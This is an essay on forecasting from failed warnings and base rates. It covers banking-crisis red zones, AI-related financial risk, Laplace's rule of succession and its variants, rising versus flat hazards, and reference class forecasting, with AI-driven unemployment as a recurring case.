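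Americans argued in the 2000s that they had the world's most sophisticated financial system and that central bankers now understood how to keep an economy stable. Meanwhile, house prices rose by about 92% after inflation between 1996 and 2006, compared with 27% over the previous 106 years. Loungani told Bloomberg News that economists had spent much effort in earlier booms explaining why the business cycle had been tamed.

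In finance, people say "this time is different" to dismiss a warning, but in the debate about jobs, the person who says it is usually issuing one. Both ask their listeners to set aside a long record, though the financial record is full of disasters and the record of total employment has hardly any.

Someone who treats the phrase as a sign of error will therefore heed warnings of a crash and ignore warnings of mass unemployment. Both responses may be sensible, but only because of the base rates. A forecaster who knows those rates can ignore the wording and ask whether the alleged change is large enough to move the estimate away from them.

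Even in finance, the phrase "this time is different" isn't a reliable sign of error. Reinhart and Rogoff started from crises and looked back at what people had said beforehand. People surely said much the same in booms that ended quietly, but a history of crises leaves those booms out. To find out how often the optimists were right, a researcher has to start from booms, whether or not they ended in crisis.

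### The red zone

Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, did this for 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They used an existing list of banking crises, which counts a crisis when bank shares fall by more than 30% and banks fail widely, or when short-term lenders pull their money out of the banks in a panic. A crisis began in 4% of country-years. (A country-year is one country in one year, such as Sweden in 1991.)

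They then looked for conditions under which the chance was higher. They defined a business red zone and a household red zone, each of which requires fast borrowing and fast-rising prices together:

- A country is in the *business red zone* when business debt has risen by more than 9 percentage points of GDP in three years, which puts it in the top fifth of all country-years, and share prices have risen by more than about 30% after inflation, which puts them in the top third.
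- A country is in the *household red zone* when household debt has risen by more than 7.6 points of GDP in three years and house prices by more than about 13% after inflation. These cut-offs also mark the top fifth and the top third.

Once a country was in the business red zone, a crisis began within one year 13% of the time and within three years 45% of the time. For the household red zone, the figures were 14% and 37%. In normal times, with neither borrowing nor prices growing quickly, a crisis began within three years about 7% of the time.

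Rapid growth in business debt and soaring share prices matter much more together than either does alone. When business debt grew quickly but share prices did not, a crisis followed within three years 19% of the time. When share prices soared but debt grew more slowly, the figure ranged from 9% to 19%. Greenwood and colleagues interpret the combination as a sign that lenders have become too willing to lend, which pushes prices up until borrowers disappoint lenders.

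Of the 50 crises in the sample, 32 came within three years of either kind of red zone. In many of the others, debt or prices had grown almost fast enough to qualify as a red zone.

The United States entered the household red zone in 2002 and stayed there through 2006. Greenwood and colleagues, who also account for how many other countries are overheating at the same time, put the American chance of a crisis within three years at 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006. The crisis came in 2007. Someone who had warned every year from 2002 that a crisis would begin within twelve months would have been wrong four times by 2006, but would have had strong evidence for the fifth warning, which proved right.

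These probabilities rest on less evidence than they seem to. The business red zone covers 75 country-years, but they come in runs, as the American ones did, and only 20 separate crises followed them. The cut-offs may also benefit from hindsight, because they come from the whole sample, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. When Greenwood and colleagues based the cut-offs only on earlier data, the results were somewhat weaker. The business red zone then added 34 percentage points to the three-year probability of a crisis instead of 38, and the household red zone added 24 instead of 30. When they ended the analysis in 2000 to check whether the results depended on the 2008 crisis, the business result barely changed and the household result became stronger.

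No crisis began within three years in 109 of the 170 country-years that countries spent in one red zone or the other. Someone who dismissed every warning with "this time is different" would have been right 64% of the time.

### Acting on a warning that is probably false

A government can reduce false alarms by waiting for more extreme conditions before it acts, but then it will miss more crises. Greenwood and colleagues show that this trade-off is steep. They also define a looser "yellow zone", which requires debt growth in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

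| Warning rule | Country-years with a warning | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises that had a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both red zones at once | 19 | 79% | 16% |
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 40% |
| Either red zone | 170 | 36% | 64% |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 20% | 82% |

A government that waits for both red zones will seldom raise a false alarm, but it will have no warning of five out of six crises. If it acts on the yellow zones instead, it will have warning of most crises but will be on alert in about 40% of all country-years.

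The best rule depends on what each mistake costs. Greenwood and colleagues work through an example in which a government makes banks hold much more capital. They assume this would make a coming crisis 30% less severe, but cost 1% of GDP a year for two years if no crisis was coming. Because output usually doesn't return to its old path after a crisis, they put the total cost of one at about 150% of a year's GDP. Acting then saves 45% of a year's GDP when the warning is right and wastes 2% when it is wrong.

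A warning from either red zone is right 36% of the time. Acting on one therefore has an expected saving of 0.36 × 45%, or about 16% of GDP, and an expected waste of 0.64 × 2%, or about 1.3%. The government should act, although the warning is probably false. With these costs, Greenwood and colleagues find that the best rule would catch 68% of crises, but only 31% of its warnings would come true. Doing almost nothing would be right only if the extra capital made a crisis just 2% or so less severe.

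The 30% is an assumption, and Greenwood and colleagues admit that nobody has good estimates of it. The figure for the cost of a crisis may also be too high, since output tends to be unusually strong just before one. But even if a crisis cost only a third as much, the expected saving would still be about four times the expected waste. Their data also suggest that false alarms do little harm by themselves, because growth was roughly normal after red zones that led to no crisis.

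The same calculation can favor ignoring a warning when acting on a false alarm does enough harm. A medical student who took Hinton's advice gave up a career in radiology because of a false alarm. But a hospital could act on the same warning cheaply by running a small trial of the software.

### The recession that did not come

The best-known warning sign of an American recession is an inverted yield curve. Long-term government debt normally carries a higher interest rate than short-term debt, and the curve inverts when the long-term rate falls below the short-term one. This usually happens because investors expect the central bank to cut rates, as it does in recessions. Campbell Harvey, the finance professor who first documented the pattern in the 1980s, counted eight inversions since the late 1960s, each followed by a recession.

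That record was partly luck. The yield curve inverted in March 2019 and a recession began in February 2020, but the pandemic caused it, and bond investors had not foreseen the pandemic a year earlier.

In 2022 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised interest rates quickly to bring down inflation. The yield curve inverted again and stayed inverted for about two years. That October, Bloomberg's economists used a model to estimate a 100% chance of a recession within a year. The Conference Board, a business research group, estimated 96%, and economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal gave an average estimate of 63%.

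No recession came, and the economy grew by 2.9% in 2023 while unemployment stayed below 4%, even though three sizeable banks failed that spring. Bloomberg's forecast scored 1, the worst possible Brier score, while the Conference Board's scored 0.92 and the survey's 0.40. Nine American recessions began between 1960 and 2022, or about one every seven years. A forecaster who had used only that base rate and said 14% would have scored 0.02.

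Some people argued at the time that conditions were different, including Harvey, who wrote at the start of 2023 that his indicator was probably giving a false signal. He argued that employers were so short of workers that people who lost their jobs could quickly find others, and that the yield curve had become so famous that firms were already being careful because of it. He was right that a recession wasn't coming, though those may not have been the reasons.

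But the same kind of argument had failed before. In March 2006 Ben Bernanke, then the new chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that the flat yield curve did not point to a serious slowdown. He also had reasons, including that investors were accepting unusually little extra interest for holding long-term bonds. A severe recession began 21 months later.

The two arguments sounded equally clever, but the other warning signs would have helped tell them apart. In 2006 the United States was deep in the household red zone, while in 2022 household debt was about the same share of GDP as it had been three years earlier. This difference is easier to see in hindsight, and Greenwood and colleagues designed their red zones to anticipate banking crises, which are much rarer than recessions.

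### AI shares and AI debt

In November 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) said that the dominance of a few large firms raised the possibility of an AI-related bubble, according to investingLive's *ECB sounds warning on "bubble" in AI stocks* (2024). A year later, Channels TV reported that the ECB's vice-president, Luis de Guindos, spoke of the risk of an "accident" but added that companies were healthier than in the dotcom bubble of the 1990s and that the two periods were not directly comparable. In May 2026 the ECB warned about how American AI companies were raising money, and the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) reported the ECB's concern about European exposure to private lenders in the United States.

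By November 2026 the ECB had stopped playing down the comparison. Lichtenberg (2026) explains why in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. Technology companies sign long contracts to use data centers owned by others, who borrow against the promised payments. The contracts work much like debt, but under American accounting rules they do not appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. The ECB put such commitments at more than $4 trillion for eight companies, and the Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion for seven.

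Chipmakers also lend money to their customers or buy stakes in them, so they fund part of the demand for their own chips. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's current vice-president, writes in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that this makes the real demand hard to gauge.

In November, the Federal Reserve published the US figures relevant to how much of this is a red zone. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary for the Chinese business site Yicai, gives the main ones.

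| Condition | Three-year cut-off | United States in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices after inflation | Up more than about 30% | Probably met: up more than 60% in the three years to the end of 2025, and valuations are still high |
| Business debt relative to GDP | Up more than 9 points | Not met: still falling gradually |
| House prices after inflation | Up more than about 13% | Almost certainly not met: growth is slow |
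| Household debt relative to GDP | Up more than 7.6 points | Not met: falling, and below its historical median |

Only the condition on share prices looks met. Total business debt has grown more slowly than the economy, even though AI companies and their suppliers had issued more than $680 billion of debt in 2026 by October, against $130 billion in all of 2023. They account for about 31% of the bonds issued by financially strong companies outside finance. In the data that Greenwood and colleagues collected, countries with soaring share prices and flat or falling business debt had a crisis within three years about 10% of the time, no more often than the average country. On the official figures, the AI boom does not raise the chance of a banking crisis much.

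The objection is that the official figures leave out the commitments that worry the ECB. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so the Federal Reserve's figure of $3 trillion is more than 9% of GDP and the ECB's $4 trillion is about 13%. If the companies signed most of these contracts in the last three years, counting all of the ECB's figure as debt would probably put the United States in the business red zone, where the historical chance of a crisis is 45%. Counting half of the Federal Reserve's figure would leave the country well outside that zone, with a chance of perhaps 11%.

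Counting all of these commitments seems too much. Some of the contracts pay for years of electricity and services as well as buildings. Data-center owners have already borrowed against others, and the official figures include at least part of that borrowing. The cut-off of 9 points also comes from past booms in which nobody counted such commitments. Still, a forecaster who sticks to the official 10% assumes that a new way of borrowing is harmless because the old statistics do not record it, and investors made a similar mistake before 2008. In December 2007 the American bank Citigroup had to take back $49 billion of assets that it had kept off its books. An estimate between 10% and 20% over three years seems defensible, as does raising it quickly if the official debt ratio starts to rise.

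This is an estimate for a banking crisis. AI shares could collapse without one, as technology shares did after 2000, when the American market lost about half its value. This time, however, the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers and the firms that finance them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The ECB considers European banks well able to absorb shocks and worries more about losses reaching them through funds and other lenders.

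None of the ECB's warnings gave a date or a probability, so nobody can score them, and it would be unfair to call them false alarms just because no crash has followed. The first warning is only two years old, and even in the business red zone, countries went two years without a crisis 73% of the time. Two quiet years should therefore lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk only a little.

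## How much should each failed warning lower the probability?

The oldest method for turning a record of failed warnings into a probability is the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774. If an event has not happened in any of n trials, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. Someone who knew nothing about the sun except that it had risen on each of the past eight mornings would put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at one in ten.

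On a generous count, there have been seven well-known warnings that machines would put large numbers of people out of work. They came from Elizabeth I, Ricardo, Clague, Kennedy, the signatories of *The Triple Revolution*, the union leader whom Rifkin quoted, and Frey and Osborne as most readers understood them. None came true for the workforce as a whole. The rule therefore gives the next such warning a 1/9 chance, or about 11%, of coming true.

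Laplace assumed that every trial has the same chance of producing the event and that trials do not affect one another. Since that chance is unknown, he started by treating every value between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Seven trials without the event make the high values implausible, and the average of all the values, weighted by their updated probabilities, is 1/9. Adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without, gives the same result, one event in nine trials.

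### What counts as a trial

A forecaster who counts years instead of warnings gets a different answer from the same history. Machines have not caused lasting mass unemployment in the roughly 200 years since Ricardo changed his mind, so the chance for next year is 1/202, or 0.5%. The chance of a decade without it is the product of the chances for each year, 201/202 × 202/203 × … × 210/211, which simplifies to 201/211. The chance that it happens within the decade is therefore 10/211, about 4.7%.

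The 11% is the chance that the next warning will come true, and the 4.7% is the chance that mass unemployment will arrive in the next ten years, whether or not anyone warns of it. As with crashes, a forecaster should estimate the chance of the event from the number of years on record, not the number of failed warnings.

With a short record, the estimate depends on whether forecasters count trials in years or decades. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other counts ten one-year trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. They disagree because each unwittingly started with a different assumption before seeing any data. The decade-long trial implies a 50% chance of an earthquake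 in the first ten years, and the one-year trials imply 91%.

Sevilla and Erdil recommend treating time as continuous. After T quiet years, the chance of another t quiet years is then 1/(1 + t/T), whatever unit of time is used. For the earthquake region this gives 50%. For 200 years without mass unemployment it gives a 4.8% chance of the event in the next decade, almost the same as Laplace's rule, because the choice of unit matters little when the record is long.

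The choice of start date matters far more. If the count begins in 1956, when AI research began as a field, the same formula gives 12.5% for the next decade. If it begins in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, the formula gives 71%. Anyone who argues that AI has changed the conditions is in effect proposing a later start date, and with this formula a recent start date alone makes almost anything look imminent.

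### A better starting point

That absurdity comes from Laplace's assumption that the first trial has a 50% chance of success. The researcher Tom Davidson ran into the problem when he tried to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human for no more money. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, he points out that someone who applied the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years.

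His cure is to choose the chance for the first year from common sense and from the history of comparable technologies, and then to let the quiet years reduce it. In the simplest version, if the chance in the first year is 1/M, it falls to 1/(M + n) after n quiet years. For AGI, Davidson favored a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100. Starting from 1/300, 64 quiet years lower the annual chance only to 1/364, which is a fall of less than a fifth. He concluded that the absence of AGI by the end of 2020 was not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036. (His own estimate for 2036 was about 8%, but he had deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI already was. A forecaster in 2026 would have to put it back in.)

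*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends much the same fix for unprecedented events. A forecaster who put the chance of mass unemployment at 1% per year 200 years ago would now put it at 3.2% for the next decade. One who started at 0.1% per year would now put it at 0.8% for the next decade, and the 200 years without mass unemployment would have lowered that estimate by only about a sixth. The record lowers the estimate most for forecasters who began by expecting the event soon.

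Laplace's rule also gives no weight to the possibility that the event can't happen at all, so it implies that the event will come eventually, however long the record of failures. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed starting with a 50% chance that the event never happens and applying Laplace's rule to the other 50%. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, show that the chance of the event on the next trial is then 1/(n + 2)² after n failures. After seven failed alarms, the probability that the event is impossible is 8/9, and the chance that the next alarm is right is 1/81, or 1.2%. That chance would be 5.9% if the forecaster had started with a 10% chance of impossibility, and 11% under Laplace's rule, which starts with none.

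### Confident warnings and cautious ones

All seven alarms have counted equally so far, although some of the people who raised them were much surer than others. To take account of this, suppose a theory describes some danger, and let p be the forecaster's probability that the theory is right. If it is right, each warning has a chance h, the hazard, of being followed by the event. If it is wrong, the event never happens. The chance of n quiet warnings is then (1 − h)ⁿ if the theory is right and 1 if it is wrong. After n quiet warnings, the probability that the theory is right is

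p(1 − h)ⁿ / (p(1 − h)ⁿ + 1 − p)

Each failed warning multiplies the odds on the theory by 1 − h. This factor is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis relative to another. Someone who starts at 20% should fall to about 13% after five failed warnings with h = 10% each, and to about 2.4% after a single failed warning with h = 90%.

| Probability stated in each warning | After 1 failure | After 5 failures | After 10 failures |
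|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.7% | 18.4% | 17.0% |
| 10% | 18.4% | 12.9% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 2.4% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Twenty-two failed warnings at 10% count against a model as much as one failed warning at 90%. A failed warning at 100%, like the one Bloomberg's economists gave in October 2022, refutes the model behind it. Hinton called his prediction "completely obvious", so its failure counts nearly as much. The formula judges a theory and its date together, so it would have rejected his sound theory about machines and scans along with his five-year deadline.

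People who collect failed predictions rarely record how sure the predictors were. Most of the seven warnings about machines came with no probability, so a forecaster has to guess h to work out how much each one should count. That guess matters more than whether the list has seven entries or ten.

### Warnings that share a source

Both calculations assume that each warning is a separate test, but warnings often come in clusters. Kennedy's remark and *The Triple Revolution* came two years apart, during the same spell of worry about the same machines, and both proved wrong when unemployment was low in the late 1960s. Counting them as one leaves six warnings and raises Laplace's estimate from 11% to 12.5%. That difference is small, but counting repeated warnings separately can cause a much larger error. A researcher who searched the newspapers of the 1960s could easily find 70 articles with the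 same warning, and Laplace's rule would then give the next warning a 1.4% chance of coming true, although the extra articles added no new tests.

The formula should also count failed warnings from the same model as one failure. Five such warnings at 10% should lower the listener's probability from 20% to 18%, not 13%.

The same discount applies when people who give warnings agree. When several heads of AI companies predict mass unemployment in the same year, they have seen much the same test results and heard each other's arguments. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one opinion, but much weaker than several independent ones.

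A failed warning should also count for less if people acted on it. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits, so the uneventful New Year was weak evidence about what unrepaired software would have done. The same applies to a lesser degree to Kennedy's warning, since a tax cut helped bring unemployment down.

### When the danger grows

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people dismiss repeated warnings too easily. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens with 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

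The doctor was worried about a lethal threshold that nobody had located, and never claimed that any particular dose would kill. Some threshold had to exist, because even water is toxic in large enough amounts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the doctor thought the lethal dose was equally likely to fall in each 100 mg band up to 1,000 mg. The first 100 mg then carries a 10% risk. Once the patient has survived 500 mg, only five bands remain, so the next 100 mg carries a 20% risk. After 900 mg, the last band is certain to kill. Laplace's rule, applied to the first five bands as five trials without a death, would have lowered the estimate from 50% to 14%. In this case, each dose the patient survives should make the doctor more worried about the next one.

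Alexander's other main example involves cautious warnings and doesn't depend on the danger growing. During the war in Ukraine, some commentators argued that Russia had not escalated after any of the new weapons the United States had sent, so the people who feared escalation were wrong. Alexander compares a theory that each new weapon carries a 2% chance of a Russian nuclear strike with a theory that the chance is zero. Someone who starts out thinking the two theories are equally likely should still give the 2% theory a 48.5% probability after three weapons and no strike.

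He also limits the argument. A character he calls Penny Panic says before every election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. They win several times and democracy survives. There is no reason to think the chance rises with each election, so a listener should treat it as constant and stop trusting Penny. If the listener thinks the chance is negligible, Penny says it is 90%, and he trusts her as much as himself, his estimate starts at 45%. It should fall to 0.09% after three Republican terms without a dictatorship. If Penny had said 2%, he should have lost hardly any trust in her.

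Losing trust in Penny only returns the listener to the estimate he had before she spoke. Alexander admits that he forgot this when people questioned Joe Biden's mental fitness. He ignored the new claims in 2024 because earlier ones had looked false. But by his figures, an old man has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, regardless of who is making the claims.

### Is the hazard from AI rising?

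Alexander thinks AI is like the drug. He would be surprised if AI in 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists, so he thinks there must be a threshold. In his view, critics who point to earlier models that people feared but that proved harmless are reasoning like the patient. He is right about capability. Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted calendar years as trials, 8% when he counted the work of researchers, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. The more realistic measures gave higher figures because the amount of research and computing power was growing, so each year contained more trials than the last. In his models where AI has to pass several milestones in order, the chance of success starts very low, climbs to a peak and then slowly declines.

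Any drug becomes toxic at some dose, but automation need not ever cause mass unemployment. Power looms, tractors and computers each automated more than what came before, yet enough new tasks appeared to keep people in work. If that continues, the hazard is flat and people who warn of mass unemployment are in Penny's position. But they are in the doctor's position, with a rising hazard, if AI leaves fewer and fewer new tasks for people.

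Quiet years barely help a forecaster tell a flat hazard from a rising one. In an invented example, one hazard stays at 0.5% a year, while the other starts at 0.1% and doubles every two years. The chance of ten quiet years is 95% with the flat hazard and 93% with the rising one. Over the following ten years, the chance of the event is 5% with the flat hazard and 96% with the rising one. A forecaster who gave the rising hazard a weight of only 10% would have to put the chance of the event in that second decade at about 14%.

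Karl Popper made a general version of this point to argue that even the right kind of evidence doesn't always settle a question. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) adapts his example. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and another is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are white. A person who looks only in Raleigh can count white swans forever without changing the relative probability of the two hypotheses. Popper called this result "shattering". For a forecaster, it is mainly a reason to look for evidence that competing hypotheses predict differently.

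A doctor who feared a rising hazard would run blood tests after each dose to see whether the results were getting worse, rather than wait for the patient to die. Forecasters can likewise check whether each more capable generation of AI does more damage to jobs than the last. If the hazard is rising, employment in the most exposed occupations should fall further behind other occupations as the models improve, and people who lose those jobs should take longer to find new ones. If the hazard is flat, the gap should stay about the same while the models get much better.

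The results so far weakly favor a flat hazard. Up to 2024, employment grew even in the American occupations most exposed to Microsoft's chatbot, and radiologists still prosper. But the employment data end when the models were far weaker than they are now, and a patient's blood tests at 250 mg would also have looked normal. The capability hazard has clearly risen. It is still unclear whether the unemployment hazard rises with it, so a forecaster should give both possibilities some weight.

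### Survivors and their records

Some people argue that failed predictions of human extinction prove nothing, because nobody would be left to record a successful one. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies this argument to doomsday preachers, who may be good forecasters despite their record of failures. The idea comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which argues that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented their existence.

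Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of striking in some past period, and intelligent life had a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 100 such worlds, 50 would escape the catastrophe and intelligent life would survive it on five more. Only five of the 55 worlds that still have intelligent life, or 9%, would have a catastrophe in their past, although it struck half of the 100.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivors can still trust their record. Only survivors can look back on failed predictions, which biases the record, but survival is itself evidence that the danger was small, and this cancels the bias. If life has a 1% chance of dying out each century on 1,000 planets and a 50% chance on another 1,000, about 904 of the safer planets and one of the dangerous ones will still have inhabitants after ten centuries. On all of these planets, people have heard preachers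 predict the end and be wrong. That record badly misleads the inhabitants of the one dangerous planet, but someone who doesn't know which kind of planet he lives on should conclude that it is very probably one of the safer ones.

A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* reached the same conclusion with a coin and a painted tile, and the post's author objected that a person can see a tile of the wrong color but can't observe his own absence. Thomas replies to such objections that a belief should depend on the evidence a person has, and that whether he could easily have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself. In his example, an angler uses a net with six-inch holes, which catches only large fish. Normally she can't learn anything about small fish from her catch. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good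 evidence that there are no small ones. Philosophers still dispute how to reason from one's own existence, but Thomas's argument is stronger than the objection.

The survivor effect doesn't apply to warnings about jobs and markets, even if it does to warnings about extinction. Unemployed people and ruined investors survive to report what happened, and economists have recorded the handloom weavers' wages and dozens of banking crises in detail. If machines had caused lasting mass unemployment somewhere in the past two centuries, the evidence would exist.

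### Patience without limit

If a cautious warning loses little probability when it fails, a person can go on repeating it forever. "Machines will one day cause mass unemployment" survives every quiet year, and its defenders can always say that there has not been enough automation yet. Popper held that a theory earns respect by making specific predictions that could turn out wrong. Martin and colleagues explain that good theories therefore tend to be improbable, because the more a theory claims, the less likely it is to be true. A warning without a date is likely to be true mainly because it is so vague.

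Stating a yearly probability solves most of this problem, because it determines how much each quiet year should count against the theory. If the stated chance is 2% a year, the odds on the theory halve after 34 quiet years and fall to a tenth of their starting value after 114. That is slow, but it is much easier to check a forecaster who makes many such warnings about separate dangers. Out of 100 independent warnings at 2%, about two should come true, and the chance that none does is 13%.

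A failed warning lowers the odds on a theory more if it gave a high probability, and sooner if it gave a near date. Amodei has warned that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, but "could" is not a probability. If he had said 25%, five years without that unemployment would cut the odds on his theory by a quarter, and if he had said 75%, by three-quarters. Without a number, his critics will say he was wrong, his defenders will say he only raised a possibility, and neither side will be able to show how much credibility he should lose.

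A prediction of a rising hazard needs even more detail, because the forecaster can explain any quiet period by saying that the rise comes later. The doctor could have named the dose that would change her mind. Someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment can likewise name a capability and a period, for example by predicting that unemployment will pass 10% within five years of AI being able to do most office work. If AI reaches that level and unemployment stays low over those five years, the forecaster can no longer explain the failure by saying that AI is not yet capable enough.

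### Changes of mind that a forecaster can predict

A forecaster who thinks a danger is real but unlikely shouldn't lower the estimate in advance, even though the next year will probably be quiet and a quiet year will lower it. In the earlier example, p is 20% and h is 10%, so the event has a 2% chance of following the next warning. If it happens, the probability that the theory is right rises to 100%. If it doesn't, which is 98% likely, the probability falls to 18.4%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is exactly 20%, the same as the current estimate. A forecaster can often predict the direction of the next change, but the weighted average of all the possible changes has to be zero.

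Consistent forecasters can give at most a 10% chance that their estimate of an event's probability will later rise to at least ten times its present value. Suppose a skeptic gives mass unemployment by 2036 a 1% chance, based on 200 quiet years. The skeptic would raise that to 20% if an AI system could do the whole of an accountant's job, and thinks such a system has an even chance of arriving by 2030. Then the skeptic's estimate should already be at least 10%, before any such system arrives, because half of 20% is 10%.

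People who issue warnings make the opposite mistake. A forecaster might give mass unemployment by 2036 a 90% chance, but also see a 50% chance that unemployment will still be normal in 2030, in which case they would lower their forecast to 50%. These numbers are inconsistent. Even if mass unemployment were certain to follow in the other case, today's forecast could be at most 75%, the average of 100% and 50%.

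## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

An estimate based on a record depends on which cases the record includes, and changing the start date changes that reference class. Mass unemployment looked imminent when the count started at ChatGPT instead of in Ricardo's time.

### Kahneman and Tversky's procedure

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noticed that people planning a project think through its parts and ignore how long similar projects took. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but with ten independent problems, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the American military that they turned into an article in 1979, proposes a five-step correction. Its main example is a publisher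 estimating how many copies a book will sell.

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known. For a novel, it could be the author's other books, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels.
2. Find the average outcome in the class and how widely outcomes vary. Suppose these books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. An editor who loves the manuscript might say 12,000.
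4. Judge how predictable such outcomes are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best measure is the correlation between past forecasts and results. An editor without records can ask how often he would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If that share is p, then 2p − 1 is a rough substitute, so 80% gives 0.6.
5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average. The corrected estimate is the average plus the predictability times the gap between intuition and average, or 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

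An editor who picks the better seller only half the time has a predictability of 0, so he should forecast 4,000 for every book, even the ones he likes most.

The last step shrinks most predictions of sudden change. Suppose an analyst expects AI to cut employment in some profession by 60% within ten years. Similar technologies raised employment by 5% on average in the professions they entered, and he thinks he could pick the harder-hit of two professions 60% of the time. His predictability is 0.2, so the corrected forecast is 5 + 0.2 × (−65), a fall of 8%. (The numbers are invented.)

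Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to object that the procedure will almost never forecast an exceptional outcome. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. But a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm, as with financial crises, so a forecaster whose audience fears the extreme case should report the spread of outcomes as well as the corrected estimate. The details of a case narrow that spread very little. Under standard statistical assumptions, when predictability is 0.4, the likely range is still 92% as wide as the range for the whole class.

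They admitted that some questions, such as when someone will find a cure for leukemia, have hardly any reference class. In such cases they suggested changing the question. For example, two development projects may be too different to compare by cost, but forecasters can easily compare how far each exceeded its budget.

### Where the method works

Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, later applied it to public works, where the records are unusually good. He and Dirk Bester collected the costs and benefits of 2,062 public projects of eight types, including bridges, dams and railways, in 104 countries, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021). Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, cite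 average cost overruns of 40% for railways, 73% for information technology, 96% for dams and 157% for the Olympic Games. A planner with a careful budget for a new dam can look up how far such budgets have usually fallen short and add a margin.

Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for major projects in 2003. In 2005 the American Planning Association urged planners to use it alongside their usual methods (Flyvbjerg, *From Nobel Prize to project management*). *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 107 major projects and found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the method was introduced. American projects, whose planners mostly did not use it, stayed within budget less often than planned, while British projects did so more often than planned. The method works by raising the budget, so these results show that forecasts improved,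 not that construction costs fell.

Other tests have been mostly favorable. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found the method often beat conventional estimates, especially early in a project. It offered little benefit to Iceland's road administration, which was already forecasting costs well. Applied to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it would have blocked some good dams as well as bad ones, leaving the portfolio no better overall. Some critics also doubt that optimism causes most overruns, and blame complexity and honest error instead.

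The method does well with dams and railways because people have finished many of them and measured the outcomes the same way each time. Similarity also matters. In one study of a construction project, the method beat rival methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

Flyvbjerg has argued that the method helps most with projects that the people in charge have never attempted. Other people may still have attempted similar projects. Uganda's planners had little experience of large dams when they planned the one at Bujagali, but they could consult the record of dams elsewhere. A machine that could do most human work would be new to everyone, so Flyvbjerg's argument doesn't show that the method suits AI.

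### The reference class problem

Having plenty of data doesn't settle which reference class to use. In an invented example, an insurer's records show that 8% of 50-year-old smokers die within ten years, against 1% of 50-year-old marathon runners. A 50-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to both groups. The insurer can use probability theory to calculate with either figure, but not to decide which one applies to this person.

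Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In the first half of the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That advice fails here because the insurer has records on smokers and on marathon runners but too few on people who are both. In a study of 52 projects that Cantarelli and colleagues describe, narrowing the class by matching past projects on more features made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because it left fewer projects to learn from.

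The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem also affects people who define probability as a degree of belief, or as a tendency built into the world. Many people think it affects only those who define probability as a frequency. Under all three definitions, people have to say what a man's chance of dying depends on, and the answer changes with how they describe him. In Hájek's view, the accounts that avoid the problem do so by leaving it unclear why anyone should use probabilities to decide what to do.

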